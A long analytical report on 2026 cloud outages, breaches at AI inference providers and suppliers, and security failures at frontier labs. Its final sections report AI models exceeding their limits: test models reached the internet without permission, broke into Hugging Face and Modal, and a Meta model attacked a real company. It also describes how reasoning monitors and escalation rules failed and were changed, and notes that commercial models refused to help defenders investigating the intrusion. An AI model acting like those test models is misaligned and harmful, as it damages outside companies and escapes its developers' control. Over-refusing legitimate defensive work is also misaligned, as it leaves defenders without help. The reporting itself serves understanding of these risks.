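In all four cases, an automated system distributed data that exposed an older defect, and did so faster than anyone could notice. Providers test new code for days or weeks but often treat lists, settings and descriptions as harmless. Microsoft, for example, rolled out new Front Door software over two to three weeks but customers' settings in five to ten minutes.

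Security is one reason these companies distribute changes quickly. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare want to respond to new attacks within minutes, and Front Door's settings include firewall rules. After the October failure, Microsoft slowed the distribution of settings to about 45 minutes, so a customer who needs to block an attacker must also wait longer. Pressure to respond quickly to attacks can therefore make widespread outages more likely.

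Security updates can cause the same problem. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, many postponed operating system and security updates resumed at nearly the same time. The surge overloaded a management service and disrupted networking in 33 regions for almost six hours. A day earlier, a planned deployment had cleared stored data at a busy time and interrupted the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, in one Swedish region. Health checks then prolonged the failure by repeatedly restarting the overloaded servers, much as they had at AWS.

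### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in less than a week in November 2026 led many people to suspect a common cause. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), US officials and the companies involved said there was no sign of a link or an attack. The stated causes have little in common.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
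|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router that flooded the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Systems that did not restart after patching |

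The first two outages did the most damage. Microsoft (2026) blames its outage on a Windows defect in the servers that connect users to its email service. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 450 million users could not send or receive email. That figure may include everyone who uses the service, not just those who lost it, since Microsoft says only that users "may have been unable" to connect.

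The FAA, which runs US air traffic control, grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours after a contractor installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The router set off a flood of connection attempts that overwhelmed 25-year-old routers elsewhere and disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres (Funk and Freking, 2026, *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop*). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights (PBS News, 2026, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*). The same type of router had passed its tests before installation (Silverman, 2026, *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing*), and investigators had not yet established why this one failed. The case shows that a failure can spread in the same way through an organisation's own network, without a cloud provider being involved.

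Only the NSA outage has a reported connection to AI. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this patching had stopped some NSA systems from coming back up. Microsoft denies that AI caused its outage but has not said what the underlying network fix it began installing over the summer was for.

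Timing alone is weak evidence of a link. After two very large failures, reporters were probably more likely to cover a smaller one, such as the interruption to Apple's music and app services. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system also came to light that month, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report no connection between it and the outages.

### Whether a cascading cloud failure has now happened

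In June 2023, the Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Reassurance Project* (2023) reported that no major cloud provider had yet suffered a large disruption with cascading effects. That is no longer true. In the AWS failure, one missing address disabled a database, then the supply of new virtual machines, then the equipment that distributes traffic, interrupting other companies' services along the way. The Azure Front Door failure was global. CrowdStrike's failure was probably more costly than either, although CrowdStrike is a cloud provider only in a loose sense because it does not rent out computing.

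The failures so far have been much smaller than the disasters insurers prepare for. The Carnegie report cites two scenarios from Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. In one, a three-day cloud disruption costs the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union up to $53 billion. In the other, a week-long failure of a single provider costs the United States up to $19 billion. The AWS failure lasted less than 15 hours, and one estimate puts its cost at $500 million to $650 million. Recent outages show that a failure can spread widely, but no cloud outage has yet done lasting damage to an economy.

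### How analysts estimate losses

Analysts usually estimate the cost of an outage without adding up every customer's actual losses. They estimate how many companies relied on the failed service, how long each was without it and how much an hour of lost work costs, then subtract whatever the companies recover later.

The last step can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a retailer takes $1 million an hour, half of it through a system that fails for six hours. It loses $3 million in sales during the outage. If customers make 60% of those purchases the next day, the final loss is $1.2 million. If they make only 20%, it is $2.4 million, twice as much for the same outage.

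The best-known estimate of an outage's cost is $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike failure. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services for insurers, published the figure in July 2024 as an estimate of direct losses at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, excluding Microsoft. It leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and nearly all foreign companies, so the worldwide loss must have been higher. *The State as Tenant*, a student essay (Commuri, 2026), instead presents the $5.4 billion as the total economic loss and compares it with about $800 million in insured claims.

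Dividing one figure by the other suggests that insurance covered about 15% of the loss. If the $800 million includes claims from companies outside the Fortune 500, the share was lower. The AWS estimate of $500 million to $650 million also comes from Commuri, who credits Parametrix but gives the wrong date for the outage.

Losses from outages are uneven, which averages do not show. *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* (Jacobson) cites Uptime Institute figures that put the cost of more than half of major outages above $100,000, and of about one in five above $1 million. These figures are a poor measure of harms such as a delayed operation or a missed benefit payment.

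### Why shared dependence is hard to insure

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times, but dependence on one provider concentrates the losses in rare years. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, pays about $10 million in a typical year if the losses are independent. If the losses occur only when a shared provider fails, the insurer needs access to $1 billion for the one year in 100 when all the companies claim, and holding that much in reserve is expensive.

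Insurers can spread hurricane risk across regions, but the risk of a cloud outage is harder to spread because a provider's customers are in every country and industry. Insurers also cannot see how much each company depends on a provider, or which providers its suppliers use. They have long been reluctant to cover business losses from power and internet failures, which can also stop a cloud service. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, argues that policies need to cover failures at suppliers as well as in a company's own systems.

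Many insurers cap or exclude losses from a widespread failure. Policies also commonly pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, which rules out many short outages. Commuri estimates that 85% to 95% of the losses from seven large outages between 2020 and 2025 were uninsured. US cyber insurance became 4% cheaper in early 2025, which Commuri takes as a sign that insurers underprice the shared risk. But those premiums also cover theft and extortion, so the fall does not show how insurers priced cloud failures.

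A large uninsured share of outage losses can be reasonable, since a company that can survive a day offline may choose to bear the cost itself. The gap matters more for small firms without savings. It also matters more for providers' incentives to prevent outages, because their customers bear most of the uninsured loss.

### What outages reveal about breaches

An outage shows which organisations depend on a supplier, including some that did not know it. When Google's cloud failed in June 2025, Spotify, Discord and services that relied on Cloudflare went down. A business that paid for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as backups for each other could have lost both in the Cloudflare failure. An attacker could use the same connections. Jacobson points out that a few companies now provide most of the internet's address lookup, login, email and security services.

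A supplier that can interrupt a service cannot always read the customer's data. Someone who erased DynamoDB's address would have disrupted the service without seeing anything in the database. Cloudflare, however, decrypts much of the traffic it filters, so an intruder there might be able to read it. CrowdStrike's software has deep access to millions of machines. The faulty file could crash them but, according to the company, could not be used to change their memory at will. An attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's full software updates could do far more, as Russian intruders did with SolarWinds' updates in 2020.

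The biggest difference between outages and breaches is how quickly they are detected. Monitoring alerted Microsoft to the Front Door failure within seven minutes, and Cloudflare's automated tests detected its failure in about ten. The intruders who forged login tokens in 2023 read email for at least a month before a customer noticed. Intruders also keep any data they copied, even after the breach is contained. A provider's record of fast recovery from outages is therefore poor evidence that it would contain a breach. The number of outages also can't be used to estimate the number of breaches, because attackers choose their targets.

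Staged releases can stop a malicious update as well as a faulty one if the damage appears during the trial. Front Door's faulty settings got through because the crash came a few minutes too late for the trial to catch it, and an attacker could write code that waits weeks before doing any damage.

Outages can also make a breach easier. The Front Door failure disrupted some of the tools customers use to detect intruders. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected organisations, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new accounts and connections "just for now". A company that routed its traffic around Cloudflare to stay online also lost Cloudflare's filtering until someone reversed the change.

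## Breaches at AI hosting firms and other suppliers

Many businesses reach AI models through companies much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. An inference provider charges customers to use trained models, which it runs on its own or rented chips. An aggregator gives customers one connection to many providers and passes each request to one of them. A prompt, the text a customer sends to a model, can therefore go through several companies, all of which can read it. In 2026, intruders broke into several of these companies.

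### From Fireworks AI to its customers

Fireworks AI is an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. It started in 2022 and had 304 employees in August 2026, according to an investor profile by Bordeaux.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords and keys that its staff and systems use to log in. In its first public notice, three days later, the company reported access to secrets but no sign that account or model data had leaked, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Its updated notice of 9 November described a more serious breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known criminal group had taken account and billing information as well as secrets. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second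 Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach also affected datasets and "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

By then Fireworks had suffered a second intrusion. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Claims Journal reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the intruder took tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

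David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the notices of three customers that traced incidents of their own to Fireworks.

| Customer | What the intruders reached | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Notion, which makes workplace software | Transcripts of chats with its AI assistant | Fireworks held the data |
| Uber | Driver's licence data | Fireworks had valid credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it |
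| Cursor, which makes a code editor | Records of what its coding agents had done | Cursor had given Fireworks a key to the storage |

The breach at Cursor's supplier also opened a possible route to Cursor's own users. Credentials left in the agents' records led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's stored copy of an extension marketplace.

Uber had given its supplier a separate environment, which is normally good practice. Its alerts never went off, probably because the intruder's logins looked like Fireworks' own.

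Notion's losses were smaller. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of the company's workspaces and that most could not be attributed. This gives the people who wrote the transcripts some protection, but also makes those people harder to warn.

Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its inference service, which by default does not retain them. This statement and Notion's notice can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Notion used Fireworks partly for classification jobs that showed customers how they were using AI, and data for such jobs may be stored much longer than data from live requests.

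Fireworks first told Notion of an incident on 2 November, and Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Fireworks did not warn Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data until 6 November, 13 days after the second intrusion. Notion could do little in the meantime, because Fireworks held the evidence.

Fireworks connects the attacks with "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Victims are more likely to discover this crime than espionage, because the charges appear on their bills.

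### How a decoy reveals that someone read a prompt

Fireworks found its own intruders, but a customer usually cannot check whether anyone is reading its prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a field study that tested for this from outside. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts, each containing decoys, to widely used AI services.

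A decoy, or canary token, is a secret that is useful only as bait. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains the method:

1. The researchers create a secret that exists nowhere else, such as a web address on a server they control, a password for such a server, or a key to an empty account in Amazon's cloud.
2. They put it in one prompt and send that prompt once, to one provider.
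3. They watch the server or account for any attempt to use the secret.
4. If someone uses it, they look up which prompt it came from and which provider received that prompt.

A hit is strong evidence that a person or program extracted the secret from that prompt, because nobody could plausibly guess a long random key. But it does not always show which company leaked the secret. The researchers sent one decoy key through an aggregator that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers, so the company they chose was not the only one to handle the prompt.

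A hit does not prove theft either, because it may come from a program that opens every web address it sees to check for malicious software. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when someone logs in with a key and searches the account for more secrets.

If nobody tries the decoy keys, that is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen the prompts. A thief may recognise the decoys, or may copy prompts without trying any keys, as a spy who wants to read business plans might. If a thief copies 200 decoys and has a 1% chance of trying each one, the chance that the researchers see nothing is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the thief tries only one key in a thousand, it is about 82%.

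### What the decoys caught

Attackers broke into at least three inference providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew it had been breached until the researchers contacted it.

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred decoy keys, which the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker obtained every request the researchers sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos concludes that the attacker almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. This inference is reasonable because the provider handled those prompts alongside the decoys.

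The thief tried some keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for files and passwords, and attempted to create new users to keep access. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November this attacker also used an AI tool designed for security testing, but only to check that the keys still worked, and the theft did not depend on it.

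Data also leaked without a break-in when sellers on one marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected whatever customers sent. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

The researchers also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened the web addresses in more than half of the decoy prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts that included an instruction not to collect or keep data. Prompts that the team sent to American hosts reselling the lab's models triggered the same program, so choosing an American company had not kept the data away from the lab.

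In another case, someone posted a decoy address in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. This is particularly good evidence that a company had kept the prompt and that people could read it, because the researchers had disclosed only the first eight characters of the address.

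The study does not show what share of inference providers have been breached. Its two million prompts make it sensitive to leaks, but an estimate of that share depends on the much smaller number of providers tested, and the team did not choose them at random. Dragos also sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the fact that the three companies did not know about their own intrusions. Ordinary breach statistics would have missed all three until an outsider investigated.

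### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter, an aggregator, offers more than 600 models from more than 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). Customers can ask it to use only endpoints with Zero Data Retention, which means that the provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model.

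Three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its no-retention list. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that OpenRouter removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution. One provider can offer many models, so the figure does not mean that 125 companies leaked data. OpenRouter notified every customer who might be affected and said the research showed no breach of its own systems.

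By 1 December, OpenRouter had not said which three providers it had dropped, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). They may not be the three that attackers broke into, because OpenRouter acted on violations of data policies as well as break-ins. People who use the same companies directly therefore cannot tell whether the decision concerns them.

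OpenRouter is adapting Dragos' method to run its own checks and tracing where providers forward requests. It will restore an endpoint to the list only after validation. These steps are sensible, but they suggest that OpenRouter had relied too heavily on providers' promises. Rašić calls the no-retention setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and advises customers to choose exact providers themselves. Rašić also argues that there was no security breach, only providers that broke their promises. That description fits the marketplace sellers well, but not the three providers whose systems had intruders in them.

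MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, said on 24 November that its security monitoring extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically. It acknowledged that these included requests that were not supposed to be retained. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax has switched the system off on the forwarding routes it confirmed and deleted the addresses. Apart from the opened addresses, MiniMax found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked.

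Dragos did not name the Chinese lab in its study, but MiniMax's account is a plausible innocent explanation for this kind of behaviour. The account would not explain people opening an address from a chat. It should also only partly reassure customers, because some private web addresses give access to anyone who has them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked.

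Together AI, an American inference provider, disclosed that one of its own AI coding agents had published a credential in a public code repository (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). The credential gave access to a private store of customer prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, which Together had kept for software testing. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the prompts, including five of Dragos' decoys, and tested secrets found in them.

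People have accidentally published credentials for as long as public code repositories have existed. The agent made the same mistake with an employee's level of access, so this was not a new kind of breach. Together's decision to keep the prompts contributed at least as much to the harm as the agent's mistake did.

### Shared software and other platforms

Inference providers also depend on the same free software. On 8 November, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to take control of a server at NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder took account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents, including chat history. Logs also exposed two cloud customers' keys.

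NEAR AI sells "confidential" processing, which uses protected hardware to keep data hidden even while a server is working on it. The company acknowledged that the intruder could have watched requests on the server that day, including confidential ones. Any other provider running the same version of SGLang could have had the same flaw, so a single flaw in the program could expose several providers at once.

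Such a failure can also spread through a software update, as it did with LiteLLM. This free software lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format, so it often handles the keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions that collected credentials from the computers that installed them. Users installed the malicious code themselves, so the attackers, unlike the intruders at Fireworks, did not need to break into a company that held its customers' data.

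In early November, three more suppliers to software companies disclosed breaches: WorkOS, which sells login features; Northflank, which hosts applications; and Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) places them in a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and use AI tools to work faster. A shared motive does not mean that the same group was responsible or that the companies had the same flaw.

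Attackers can also reach a larger supplier through a smaller one. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel reported a breach that began when an attacker broke into Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee had connected to a work account. According to Vercel, the attacker then took over the employee's Google work account.

### Suppliers to the frontier labs

Frontier AI labs have the same problem with their suppliers. On 9 November 2025, an attacker entered systems at Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website, and exported a dataset with identifying information about customers. The data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as some who had contacted OpenAI's help centre. The attacker did not get chats, passwords or payment details, according to BeyondMachines, and OpenAI said its own infrastructure was unaffected.

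SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mixpanel had more than 29,000 customers and that it was unclear which others the breach had affected. OpenAI planned stricter security requirements for its suppliers. This fits what the externality argument predicts about large customers, but smaller ones may lack the leverage to demand the same. RUSI, a British think tank, argues that companies often assume their AI suppliers are trustworthy because they lack the contractual power or technical means to check.

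The 2026 breach at Mercor could matter more to a lab's competitive position. Mercor recruits specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, to produce training data for AI labs, and it said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Instructions to these specialists can show what a lab wants its next model to learn. A thief could therefore gain some of a lab's algorithmic insights without breaching the lab itself, and might learn about several labs at once if they shared a supplier. Labs also share testing companies, and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at the three developers to one such company.

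### Giants or the companies in between

These cases support the claim that a breach can spread from a supplier to its customers, but the evidence in most of them suggests a breach at a smaller company between the hyperscale provider and the customer. The reported incidents at Together, NEAR AI and Mixpanel can be explained without a failure at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Fireworks' second breach is less clear because Greig and Claims Journal do not name the cloud provider through which the intruder came. Whatever that provider's size, the breach shows that an inference company's security depends on its own suppliers.

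How far a breach spread depended more on what customers had entrusted to a supplier than on the supplier's size. Fireworks had about 300 employees, but it held a key to Cursor's storage and a login to an environment at Uber. A cloud provider's separation between tenants cannot stop an intruder who uses credentials the customer issued. David therefore advises companies to limit what each supplier's key can open and where it can be used from, send suppliers as little data as possible, and practise cutting them off quickly.

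So far, the breaches are known to have affected far fewer customers than these suppliers have. Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers but says the first breach affected only a "limited number" of accounts. The total may rise, since its investigation was still under way in November, but there is no evidence yet that all of its customers lost data.

The recent run of breaches at small firms is also weak evidence that large companies are safer, because it may exaggerate the difference between them. Anyone can buy access to dozens of inference providers and send them decoys, and criminals who resell access soon reveal themselves by using it. The spies who stole Microsoft's signing key didn't resell access or soon reveal themselves, and a patient intruder at a hyperscale provider could leave every decoy untouched.

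The youth of these companies suggests that security may not be keeping pace with AI, but rapid growth is at most part of the explanation for their breaches. Investors valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July 2026, only four years after it started, and a company that grows this fast may easily collect customers' data and keys before it builds the staff to protect them. But Fireworks' intruders used stolen credentials, and Together's intruders found a credential in public code. Older companies with far larger security teams, including Microsoft, have made equally basic mistakes.

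## Security failures at the AI labs themselves

Some security failures start inside a frontier lab rather than at one of its suppliers. Hackers have broken into labs, an engineer has copied secrets, and staff have exposed information by mistake. In 2026, labs' own models also broke into other companies' systems.

### Intruders from outside

In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such internal messages can contain algorithmic insights. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion but not the public, which learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024.

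Bengio and colleagues also list an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the breaches at leading AI companies, though there is no public sign that the intruders were after AI models. Known break-ins at frontier labs are therefore few, and little is known about what intruders gained from them.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case is much better documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account in Google's own cloud between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving the company.

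The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They could have helped someone build a system for training models, though they were not model weights themselves. While still working for Google, Ding had founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build such a system.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for China's benefit. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts but left the trade secret convictions in place. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the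 Chinese government.

Each of those seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives $25,000. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

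The outcome makes this a weak example of state espionage. Ding's lawyers argued that he never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The case is still not reassuring about Google's defences, because if a disorganised thief could copy confidential files for a year, a careful one with a state's help could probably take more.

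Ordinary trade secret law was enough to convict Ding, but prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024, 22 months after the first uploads. The conviction also could not ensure that no copies remained.

### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

Anthropic had three lapses in March and April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes them as evidence of weak basic security:

- In March, a wrongly configured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce the model.
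- Later that month, Anthropic accidentally made the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, public.
- In April, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

The lapses differ in seriousness. An early announcement is mainly embarrassing. The source code could help rivals, or anyone looking for flaws in the tool, but it does not contain the model the tool runs on.

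The contractor case is the most worrying. The unauthorised group gained access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders. A restricted release protects the public only if the lab controls who has access, so this safeguard failed the test of readiness on its first day. But Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if the group had stolen the model's weights.

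### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no such case as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described here is one. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 reached some "incomplete models", but no frontier lab has said that any were its own.

The lack of publicly known thefts is only moderate evidence that none has happened. If spies had copied a lab's weights three times, and labs discovered and announced one such theft in four, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them would be 0.75³, or about 42%.

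There is better evidence about model theft by criminals than by governments. A criminal would probably sell a stolen model, release it or demand a ransom, all of which would be hard to hide, whereas a government could run it in secret for years.

Many criminals would find it easier to wait a few months for a comparable downloadable model than to steal one from a lab. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best models whose weights anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The option to wait gives less protection to an unreleased model with unusual hacking skill, because an attacker may want those few months' lead.

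### Models that entered other companies' systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests of their hacking skill. The Google case became public in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.

The most serious known incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also entered an account at Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief confirmed this to the press, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive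 confirms* (2026).

The damage could have spread much further, because many companies build products on files from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets and checked that its published software was clean. As far as anyone knows, then, the intrusion did not spread from the platform to its users' systems.

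### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. The table combines it with the reports from Axios and Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices a model under test using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
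| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Models break into Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about suspicious activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
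| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the break-in and another warning two weeks before it. The people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know how significant the May observations were. OpenAI's failure was partly organisational, because its staff and tools had detected the problem but the information did not reach people who understood it and could stop the tests.

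OpenAI says it discovered the break-in through its own alert of 19 July, but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the models had got out a second time until Hugging Face went public. These accounts could both be true if the alert showed that something was wrong and Hugging Face's announcement helped staff recognise what it was. In either case, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose.

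James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, counts the delay from the weekend of the break-in. If OpenAI's dates are right, it did not know for most of that time and went public a day after making the connection, though the headline could suggest that it knowingly kept quiet for ten days. Either way, the delay was just as long for Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had detected and begun to contain the intrusion by itself. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and said this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial frontier models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights, on its own machines.

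Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down the defenders who most need a capable model. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, only after the incident. Such programmes work much better for organisations that join before an attack, because investigators cannot wait for approval while intruders are still in their systems.

### What OpenAI changed

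OpenAI's main change was to monitor its tests more closely. It already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

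OpenAI has therefore also changed its rules for responding to alerts. The rules now state more clearly when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

This is an improvement, because doubt is now a reason to stop. But it depends on the system grading an alert as severe, and a model can do a lot in half an hour. The intrusion at Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend, or about 180 every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

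Other changes make it harder for a model to escape or do damage. OpenAI is separating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights. It is also continuously using its own models to attack these barriers and find weaknesses first. A week before the technical report came out, Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models.

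OpenAI also paused some training and lost research time as a result, which is some evidence against the race argument. But the pause followed a very public failure, and OpenAI had continued testing after the less public warnings in May and June.

Outsiders checked part of OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings about what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. These reviews are stronger evidence for OpenAI's account of the incident than for its new safeguards, many of which were unfinished when OpenAI described them.

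Much of the cost fell on Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire investigators. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Such a contribution would be one way to make a lab bear more of the cost it imposes on others.

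### One testing company, several labs

Several of the other incidents involved the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models' hacking skill for frontier labs. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular ran the test environments in the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and in a separate OpenAI case from 4 August. OpenAI itself ran the environment in the Hugging Face incident.

Meta had told its model to attack an invented company, but the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta and Anthropic both blamed the same configuration error by Irregular. Irregular says it has resolved the issues and is developing standards for safe testing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also stressed that no model had broken out through a sophisticated attack. That fairly corrects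 the more dramatic headlines, but it also means a simple mistake was enough to put real companies at risk.

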